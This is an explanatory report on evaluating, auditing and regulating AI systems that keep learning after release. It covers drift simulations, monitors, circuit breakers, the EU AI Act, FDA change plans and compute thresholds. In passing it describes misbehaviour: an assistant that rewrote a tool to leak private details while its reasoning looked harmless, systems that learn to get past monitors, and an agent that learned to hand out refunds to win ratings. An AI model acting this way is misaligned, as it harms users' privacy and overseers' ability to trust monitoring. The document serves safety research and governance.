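Efforts to draw out a capability may come too late if a developer tests a model only when it is ready for release, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues. Pre-deployment tests suit products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys. But a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company, because someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended.

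METR considers pre-deployment testing necessary but wants developers to put more emphasis on other measures. It wants them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asks for better security and monitoring inside the company, and more openness about models that the public can't use. Earlier tests may be run on an unfinished model, however, which will usually do worse than the final one, so a claim that the model lacks a capability needs a larger margin when it is based on such tests.

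OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a later example of the problem. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

Developers have handled internal deployment differently. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said that outsiders had finished all their tests of situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence before broad internal deployment, while another said that its external tests had ended only afterwards. OpenAI's framework covers agents used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines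 that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, so its staff could be using such a model for weeks before the public learns of the risks.

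## Evaluating how a system changes over time

When each user's copy of a system learns separately, retesting every copy after every update is infeasible. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two more limited aims. Before release, evaluators would map the kinds of behaviour the system can develop and estimate how likely each one is. After release, they would forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will change, early enough for someone to intervene.

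### From the state to a profile

After turn $t$ of session $s$, an update rule $U$ produces the system's new state $z_{s,t}$ (everything it carries forward) from the previous state, the latest input $x$, the system's output $y$ and any feedback $r$:

$$z_{s,t} = U(z_{s,t-1},\, x_{s,t},\, y_{s,t},\, r_{s,t}).$$

For a coding assistant, $x$ might be a bug report, $y$ a proposed fix and $r$ the user's decision to accept it.

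The state can include billions of weights, and nobody can compare it directly between systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it in a behavioural profile $b_{s,t}$, a much shorter list of capabilities (such as skill at planning) and propensities (such as honesty or a tendency to refuse). The profile leaves out particular facts, such as a memorised password, as well as the system's tools and permissions. An assistant could therefore become more dangerous when it gets access to a payment system, even if its profile stays the same.

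### Running a system through simulated experience

To find out which profiles a system can reach, evaluators would build a sandbox and put many copies of the system through different histories:

1. Give each copy a series of sessions. Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, use simulated users who react to the answers, or let the system choose what to do next.
2. Provide feedback through fixed rules, simulated users or the system's own reflection, and let the system learn as it would in deployment.
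3. At regular intervals, switch off learning.
4. Run capability and propensity tests, and record the profile.
5. Switch learning back on and continue.

The pause in step 3 keeps the tests from becoming part of the system's experience. If the histories are realistic, the share of copies that end up with an unacceptable profile is an estimate of how often the system will develop one in deployment.

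Realistic users may be the hardest part to build, because simulated users are usually language models with tendencies of their own. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies were distinctive to that model. When two different models debated, they tended to become more alike, but one changed more than the other. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up patterns such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. An evaluator who uses one model to play every user may therefore be measuring that model's influence on the system being tested. Repeating some of the histories with a different simulator would help check for this.

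### What the first versions found

Researchers have run small versions of this procedure. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents trade in simulated markets and update their notes or written skills up to five times. They tested a read-only copy of each agent before the first update and after every update. They also tested an agent that never learned.

Between the second and fifth updates, the control agent, which learned nothing, did worse on the same test in 23.6% of cases, so many apparent losses are just random variation. One learning method, SkillOpt, did worse slightly less often, in 20.8% of cases, but its losses were larger, averaging 12.7 in the worst tenth of cases compared with 7.5 for the control. An evaluator who ran only a few histories could easily miss such cases. However, the experiment measured trading skill, and five updates are far fewer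 than an agent might make in months of use.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to study safety. The agent was a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar and finances. It did five ordinary tasks, after which it could revise its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then switched off learning and ran five safety tests. Across three models, the assistants that had learned failed 316 of 720 tests, while those that had not learned failed none.

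The unchanged assistant had zero failures largely because the researchers searched for tests that it would pass and the changed one would fail. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the assistant failed 32% with learning and 24% without. Only the assistant that had learned failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one failed in 242, so learning also prevented some failures. These figures still come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often failures would occur in ordinary use.

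*ContinualDrive* (2026) evaluates weight updates by comparing successive versions of a driving system with the one originally deployed. It also repeats the training with another random seed to separate the effect of update order from chance. A sandbox that covers many kinds of task and months of simulated use is still only a proposal.

### Turning histories into forecasts

The sandbox would also produce training data for a predictive monitor. Each example would contain the system's state at one time, the interactions that followed and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. The monitor would learn to predict the profile from the state and the interactions by ordinary supervised learning. For instance, given an assistant's memory file and next week's planned tasks, it might estimate a 4% chance that the assistant will start skipping permission checks. Pacchiardi and colleagues also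 want the monitor to report how uncertain it is and to flag copies that are becoming less predictable.

Forecasts over long periods are harder because the system's answers affect what users ask next. Existing forecasts are much simpler. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts how a model's answers change as examples accumulate in one prompt. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) predicts how consistently a reasoning model will behave across repeated runs and how it will respond to altered inputs. Neither forecasts the effects of months of stored experience.

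### Small differences that grow

A simple model shows why some systems may be impossible to forecast far ahead. Let $d(t)$ be how far a system's behaviour has drifted from the tested version after $t$ updates. Each update multiplies the existing drift by $c$ and adds a small push:

$$d(t+1) = c\,d(t) + 0.01, \qquad d(0)=0.$$

| | 5 updates | 10 updates | 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0.9$ | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.099 |
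| $c = 1$ | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| $c = 1.1$ | 0.061 | 0.159 | 11.6 |

With $c=0.9$, the drift never exceeds 0.1, but with $c=1.1$ it passes 11 after 50 updates. After five updates the two systems still have similar drift, so a short test with noisy measurements might not distinguish them.

The same factor determines how far ahead a monitor can forecast drift. If two copies of a system differ slightly and then have identical experiences, each update multiplies the gap between them by $c$. Suppose $c=1.1$ and the monitor measures the starting drift with an error of 0.001. The error in its forecast reaches 0.1 after about 48 updates. Measuring the starting drift ten times as precisely extends this by only about 24 updates.

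In chaotic systems, small gaps also grow exponentially at first, even though the system stays within limits. The average growth rate is called the Lyapunov exponent, and in the simple model it equals $\ln c$. Weather forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon because this exponent is positive, even though meteorologists know the equations well.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that a tiny change to a reasoning model can have no visible effect until the model picks a different token, after which the changed and unchanged runs quickly diverge. But its experiments did not yield a reliable estimate of an overall exponent, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem an exponent that nobody has measured in language models. Sensitivity to small differences matters for safety only if it affects the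 profile, and experiments on wording don't establish that, since two copies can use very different words and both refuse a harmful request.

### More than one place to end up

The second obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are states it settles into and tends to stay in. An assistant whose early users reward caution might become steadily more cautious, while an identical copy with impatient users becomes more reckless. If every simulated history starts among cautious users, the evaluator will never see the reckless outcome.

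Ko and Geiping's debates are some evidence that conversations settle into stable patterns. The patterns persisted when the roles changed from opposing to neutral, and they recurred when the researchers repeated some debates with three random seeds. But each model mostly ended up in one region, which would make forecasting easier. The debates don't show that a single model has several very different end states.

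Both obstacles are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. A single pair of nearly identical histories that diverge shows sensitivity, and a single history that ends somewhere new reveals another attractor. Ruling either out requires a claim about every state the system could reach. If 300 independent simulated histories all end well, as many as 1% of histories could still end badly by the $3/n$ rule. With a million users, that could be 10,000 people, even if the simulation is perfectly realistic. An attacker can also steer a system towards a bad outcome that ordinary users would almost never reach.

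### Designing updates that stay predictable

Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose learning methods that avoid these obstacles. One option is a contractive update rule, which shrinks differences between states. The simple model is contractive when $c$ is below 1, and its drift then approaches a limit of $0.01/(1-c)$.

That limit depends on the size of the push as well as on $c$. If an attacker makes each push five times as large, the limit for $c=0.9$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Contraction also makes the system forget what it has learned. With $c=0.9$, the effect of any one lesson halves about every seven updates, which may defeat the purpose of a system meant to learn during use.

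Gated adaptation instead stops a system from accumulating more experience than the monitor can handle. With $c=1.1$, a system that stops after ten updates has drifted by only 0.16. Another kind of gate tests each proposed update and rejects those that fail. When Lin and colleagues added such a gate, the share of decisions that saved a harmful update fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share that missed an improvement rose from zero to 16.5%. The gate's tests were no better at predicting performance on new tasks, so the gate helped mainly by accepting fewer updates.

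A gate can also approve a long series of updates that make things worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a gate that runs each program for a limited number of steps. Suppose every update gains one answer that the program finds quickly and loses two that it finds slowly. The gate counts only the quick answers, so it approves every update. After $k$ updates, its score has risen from 0 to $k$ while the true score has fallen from $2k$ to $k$. A gate with a higher step limit would detect the decline. An update can also be harmless when the agent makes it but harmful in a later task. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* therefore calls for a check at each update and another when the agent uses what it stored.

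Circuit breakers pause learning or restore an earlier state when the monitor detects a problem. In the simple model with $c=1.1$, a breaker set at 0.2 would trip at the twelfth update. Restoring a saved copy of the weights is much easier than finding and removing one bad lesson, but it discards everything useful the system has learned since the copy was saved.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that stops a model from revising its own answers further once an index of drift in meaning, wording, structure and output distribution exceeds 0.44. On programming, mathematics and factual questions, average drift levelled off below 0.44 after three to five rounds. Yet the factual answers broke the researchers' rules 170 times, and more than half of these cases were fabrications, so limiting how much a system changes does not ensure that its outputs are harmless.

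### When safety training no longer comes last

Fazl Barez, who also worked on the trajectory proposal, introduced CodeBot in a January 2026 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He argues that evaluations of learning systems expire and have a "half-life". The term suggests that an evaluation's validity declines steadily, which may be too optimistic, because the agent in Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation seemed safe for 60 rounds and then suddenly became unsafe.

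Barez suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a model drifts too far from the tested version. He also hopes that researchers will be able to inspect the model's internal features. If they knew which 50 features produce refusals, they could check those after every batch of updates and perhaps notice a change before it affected the model's behaviour. He acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

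Today, a developer can train a model to be safe, audit it and release it knowing that its weights will not change. Subramani, Arike and colleagues call this the "last-mover advantage" of safety work in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in their 2026 forum series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. If a system learns on the job, its latest training comes instead from deployment, where it may be rewarded for pleasing customers or closing sales and nobody has chosen the examples with safety in mind.

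Other safeguards become less effective for the same reason. Developers can remove dangerous material from the original training data, but a learning system may encounter it later. An attacker could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete fine-tuning dataset. A system that learns from a monitor's verdicts is in effect training to get past the monitor. The post suggests withholding each update until the monitor has approved the output that produced it.

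The post also raises the possibility of giving a model a little more character training (training in the personality and values it should have) each day before redeployment. Safety training would then come last again. In the simple model, the drift levels off only if this training removes enough of it after each update. With $c=1.1$, removing 20% lowers the effective factor to 0.88, which is enough, but removing 5% lowers it only to about 1.05, so the drift keeps growing.

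The main concern in *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* is updates that have no limit and that people can't read. The paper recommends memories in plain language and updates that people can reverse. It also suggests returning control to the release version whenever the learned version diverges too far from it. These are project ideas, and its authors had no immediate plans to build any of them.

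Researchers disagree about how much a system's goals would change. In a small survey for the series, *Perspectives on continual learning*, eight of nine respondents expected learning agents to reflect on their goals. Three of seven expected this reflection to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents capable of transforming the economy.

### Whether existing safeguards are enough

For some harms, a filter that blocks harmful outputs is enough, and evaluators don't need to track how the system changes. Toxic language, for example, looks much the same whether a model learned it before or after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep such filters, but they expect a learning system to develop abilities and tendencies that filters miss or catch too late.

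Many of the failures in *SEABench* depended on context. A medical appointment that belongs in a message to an insurer may not belong in one to an employer, and a filter that checks only the message may be unable to distinguish the two cases. Das and colleagues tried a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It prevented about 90% of the harm when the assistant had changed its own instructions or memory, but only 55% when the assistant had changed its tools. One assistant had rewritten a tool to hide private details only on request, so its reasoning could look harmless while the tool exposed them.

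Others object that agents were never fully testable, because users can always combine a model with software that the model's developer has not seen. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this is a problem but consider it compatible with their proposal. Someone who builds an agent this way can still use ordinary tests if the agent doesn't learn, but would have to put the whole agent through the sandbox if it does, and repeat this after adding a new tool.

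## Audits and rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators, customers and the developer rely on an audit's finding for months after the audit. How long the finding stays true depends on what the auditor approved.

### What a finding covers

Suppose an auditor finds that CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, refuses requests for malware. If the finding is about the weights, it applies only to those weights, run the way the auditor ran them, and lapses when they change. Composer gets new weights about every five hours, so a similar finding about it would lapse before the auditor finished the report. If CodeBot keeps the same weights but writes to a memory file, the finding remains true but describes less and less of the behavior users see.

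A finding about the product covers the weights together with the inference procedure, tools, filters, budget and starting memory. That scope is enough for a system that resets after each query.

For a system that keeps what it learns, the auditor would have to approve an update rule with limits. Approving it would mean finding that every version the rule can produce within those limits is acceptable. The limits might restrict what the system learns from or how far it moves from the tested version, or they might require each new version to pass certain tests before anyone uses it. The test requirement is probably the easiest of these to check with today's methods.

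Repeated testing gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If the test requires 299 clean trials, as Kaur's does, a version just over the limit of 1% misbehaviour has nearly a 5% chance of passing. A company that releases a version every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. If 20 of those are slightly over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Keeping that chance below 5%, however many of the 1,750 are bad, requires a test that passes a bad version with a probability of at most 0.05/1,750. This takes about 1,040 clean trials per version, or 1.8 million a year, with fresh inputs each time. A large company could probably run that many automated trials for one shared model, but not for a separate copy for each of a million users.

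### What an auditor would need to see

| Material | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Inference procedure, including selection, tools, filters and system prompt | Whether the tests used the system that users get |
| Limits on attempts, tokens and time | Whether the tests reached the largest budget a user can buy |
| Starting memory, rules for writing to it, and samples of real memories | Whether the tests began from states that users reach |
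| A log of updates, with the data behind each one and its test results | Whether changes stayed within the limits, and which version caused an incident |
| Conditions for a new test | When the finding lapses |

Developers have already promised some of this by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they promise to give evaluators, as appropriate, the system prompt, past test results, the model's reasoning and the model version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The chapter doesn't list memory contents or update logs as examples, but its wording is broad enough to include them.

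Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. Composer could go through more than 130 versions in that time, so auditors would have to test one frozen version or examine the update process.

Signatories also promise not to train on outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. To keep this promise with a system that learns from use, the developer must give evaluators either a copy that doesn't learn or one that it deletes afterwards. An auditor studying how the system learns needs the second kind.

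The auditor also has to know that the deployed model is the one that was tested. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can show that two sets of weights are identical, because changing a single weight changes the hash. But it doesn't show which file the company's servers are running. Among its protections against weight theft, the Code lists hardware that can attest to the software running on it. An auditor could use similar hardware to confirm which weights a server has loaded. Even then, the hash doesn't cover the memory, tools or token budget used with the weights.

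An outsider without this access can send the same prompts to the tested and deployed systems and compare the answers. But a company may deploy several versions at once. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that companies often send randomly selected users to a new version to compare it with the current one. If 1% of requests go to an untested version, 299 random requests have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. The outsider would still have to identify which answers came from that version.

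### High-risk systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before such a system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, human oversight and risk management.

An AI system that undergoes a substantial modification counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. Under the definition CERRE sets out, a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. On its own, this definition could require a new assessment whenever a system learned something unexpected.

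Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the assessment must have covered those changes. The Act therefore allows a company to get approval for an update rule with limits.

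It is unclear how precisely a provider must describe a change for it to count as "pre-determined". "The ranking will adapt to the employer's decisions" covers almost anything a hiring system might learn, while "Accuracy will stay above 90% for every age group" is a limit that someone can test. CERRE says that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but that providers can choose how broad to make that assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but avoids repeat assessments later.

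Under Article 43, the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and education. The provider, which benefits from wide limits, therefore both writes them and is the first to judge whether they are adequate.

CERRE works through several changes to a hypothetical hiring system that the law leaves unclear:

- The employer periodically retrains it on the most recent twelve months of applications, and its performance may shift slightly across demographic groups.
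- The employer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

A change of settings is the most similar to a change in inference budget, since both can shift a system's risks while its code and training data stay the same. CERRE wants official guidance with examples of changes that do and don't count, and suggests that those that do should include new tools, agent software and system prompts that unlock new abilities. A tenfold increase in the token budget would also belong there, since it can greatly raise scores on long tasks.

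None of this binds high-risk systems yet. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the high-risk requirements for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements apply from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. The amendment left the exception for learning systems unchanged.

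Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. (Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) It is unclear whether learning alone would count as a design change. If it doesn't, a hiring system released in November 2027 could learn for years without an assessment.

### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

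The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

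CERRE gives a hypothetical European example of an update made under a plan declared in advance. A hospital uses software that estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation. The vendor recalibrates the software on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. CERRE considers this update unlikely to be a substantial modification.

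Suppose the plan fixes the software's inputs and purpose and allows retraining only on newer hospital records. Each new version must flag at least 90% of the patients in a test set who later had major complications, both overall and among those over 75. A version that flags 93% overall but only 86% of those over 75 fails, so the vendor can't release it under the plan.

The test set has to be large enough to show reliably whether a version meets the limit. If it includes only 50 patients over 75 with complications, a version that would flag 86% of such patients in the long run still has about a 28% chance of flagging at least 45 of the 50 and passing.

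The same example shows how a change can stay within its plan and still cause trouble. In CERRE's hospital, a second system uses the risk score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. When an update changes what the score means, a patient who would once have counted as high-risk may get looser thresholds. The update passed all its tests and nobody changed the alarm system, but that system now receives scores unlike those its vendor validated it on.

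This kind of plan suits a general-purpose model much less well than it suits the risk score. The risk score has one purpose, and the hospital learns within 30 days whether each prediction was right. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to define an intended purpose, and so no baseline to compare changes with. An agent might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, without anyone deciding to use it for that.

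The plan also has to cover what could go wrong. Composer's update cycle resembles a change control plan, with one source of data, a fixed method and a set of tests before each release, but the model still learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. A plan that listed only coding tests could have missed this. Malicious users make the problem worse because they look for behaviour that the plan's tests leave out.

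These plans could still work for narrow products built on general-purpose models. A company could specify that its customer-service agent may learn product names and writing style but not new refund rules, and that it must pass a fixed set of refund tests after each update. The agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation, which came to associate refunds with good ratings, would probably have failed such a test. But someone has to foresee the danger of refunds to write the test in advance, and that is much easier for one product than for a general-purpose model.

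### Updated reports on general-purpose models

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Developers who sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, with a detailed argument that its risks are acceptable.

The Code takes account of how compute at inference time affects those risks. Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting inference compute, tools and prompts or by fine-tuning the model. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. The developer must also add a safety margin in case the tests failed to reveal some of the model's capabilities or those capabilities improve later. These requirements are sensible, but they don't specify a number of tokens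 or attempts, so they leave the same room for disagreement as developers' own frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares company reports with the Code's requirements, which gives some idea of how developers interpret them. It records flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Five attempts are better than one, but a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would still fail all five about 90% of the time.

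The most useful provision for systems that change after approval requires the developer to state in its report the foreseeable conditions under which the report's argument would no longer hold. A developer could write that the argument no longer holds if the system uses more than 10 million tokens per task or keeps memory between sessions. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. The Code also lists further training, new tools and an "increase in inference compute" as possible reasons for an update, if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do.

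The deadline depends on whether the developer made the change deliberately. If so, it must finish the new risk assessment and report before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. Switching on a learning feature is a deliberate change, so the developer would have to assess it first. What the system then learns from its users would seem to fall under the looser deadline, which doesn't start to run until the developer notices the problem.

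For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools haven't changed. A developer of a learning system would have to run tests to know whether that exception applies.

### Rules that start at a level of training compute

Several regulators have used the amount of computation used in training to decide which models these duties apply to. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU treats models trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP as general-purpose and those above $10^{25}$ as posing systemic risk. In July 2025, Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* reported a threshold of $10^{26}$ in California's SB 53,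 which was then a bill and is now law.

If extra computation at inference can replace training, a developer could stay below a training compute threshold and its users could add the missing capability later by running the model with more computation. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how well inference computation substitutes for training. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP.

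He compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, the best models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much compute at inference, although the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both factors fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times, which is a fair summary.

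Token counts are also only a rough measure of compute. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about a third of the size, it uses about a third as much compute per token, so generating 25 times as many tokens would take only about eight times the compute.

Whether a 25-fold increase in compute per task protects a threshold depends on how often someone uses the model. Suppose a task takes $10^{16}$ FLOP with a model trained on $10^{26}$ FLOP, and 25 times as much with a model trained on $10^{25}$. The smaller model takes $9 \times 10^{25}$ fewer FLOP to train but uses an extra $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ per task, so it uses less compute overall for the first 375 million tasks. A company with a popular product would soon pass that number, but a group planning a few cyberattacks would never reach it.

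#### The case for keeping the thresholds

This calculation assumes that the smaller model can match the larger one if it uses enough tokens. Ruiloba Portilla's best evidence for thresholds is that it often can't. In his data, scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget, so the best results needed both more training compute and more tokens.

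A comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day supports this. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it also gained about five times as much from additional tokens. The smaller model gained more on an easier benchmark, so extra inference seems to be a poorer substitute for training when tasks are hard. Hard tasks probably matter most for safety.

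The evidence for a plateau is weaker. Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best models at each level of token use, so different points on his curves come from different models. A model that uses a huge number of tokens may be inefficient, and its low score doesn't show what a better model would do with the same budget. His benchmarks are mostly questions with short, checkable answers, and he didn't study repeated sampling. He found that the budget at which scores peak has generally grown over time. In UK AISI's cyber tests, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens.

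Even an imperfect training-compute threshold has practical advantages. Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, but they can't test a model's capabilities until it exists. If the threshold only determines who must run tests, those tests can still use large inference budgets, as the Code requires. But models below the threshold wouldn't have to be tested, so regulators may want to set it lower to leave a margin. To cover every model that could match an ordinary $10^{26}$ model by using 25 times the inference compute, the threshold would have to be about $10^{25}$.

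Lowering thresholds covers more developers, which already worries the people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that the $10^{25}$ threshold may soon cover hundreds of models, many far from the most advanced, and suggest considering thresholds based on capability as well as compute.

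Inference can also weaken thresholds by producing training data. Developers can have a model spend a lot of compute on each problem, then train a successor of similar size on its best solutions. A rule that counts only the successor's training run would miss most of that compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds no direct evidence of how much companies have done this, but the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes such data much cheaper. His other ways of averaging the trend give factors from 27 to 32,000, so the rate is very uncertain.

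### When users change the model

Learning after release causes a different problem for these thresholds, because a count of the original training leaves out the later experience that produces the capability. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that there could eventually be at least as many models as users, which "could be the nail in the coffin of model-based approaches to regulation". He uses "test-time training" to mean lasting changes, so his argument doesn't apply to systems that reset after each answer.

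In his example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent then uses it for months. Through ordinary work, the agent unintentionally teaches the model to discriminate against clients. The agent who caused the change probably had no way to detect it, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls the model.

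Wilf-Townsend sees the same difficulty for rules that target companies instead of models. Such rules examine how a developer builds and tests its systems, but much of the important change would happen afterward. This objection is weaker when the developer still hosts every copy and chooses how the copies learn, since regulators can then inspect those choices.

The EU's AI Act partly addresses changes after approval by making anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider, with the provider's duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. These rules suit a software company that adapts a model on purpose. But if an insurance agent's daily use counted as a substantial modification,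 a small office would have to arrange a conformity assessment for software it doesn't understand.

Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, for checks on individual copies, and for rules on how developers let their models change. Monitoring each copy would mean watching what people do with it, which raises privacy concerns. It would also be much harder once people run learning models on their own computers, because the developer may never see how those models change. Before releasing such models, developers would have to build in limits on what the models can learn, and those limits would have to withstand users' attempts to remove them.
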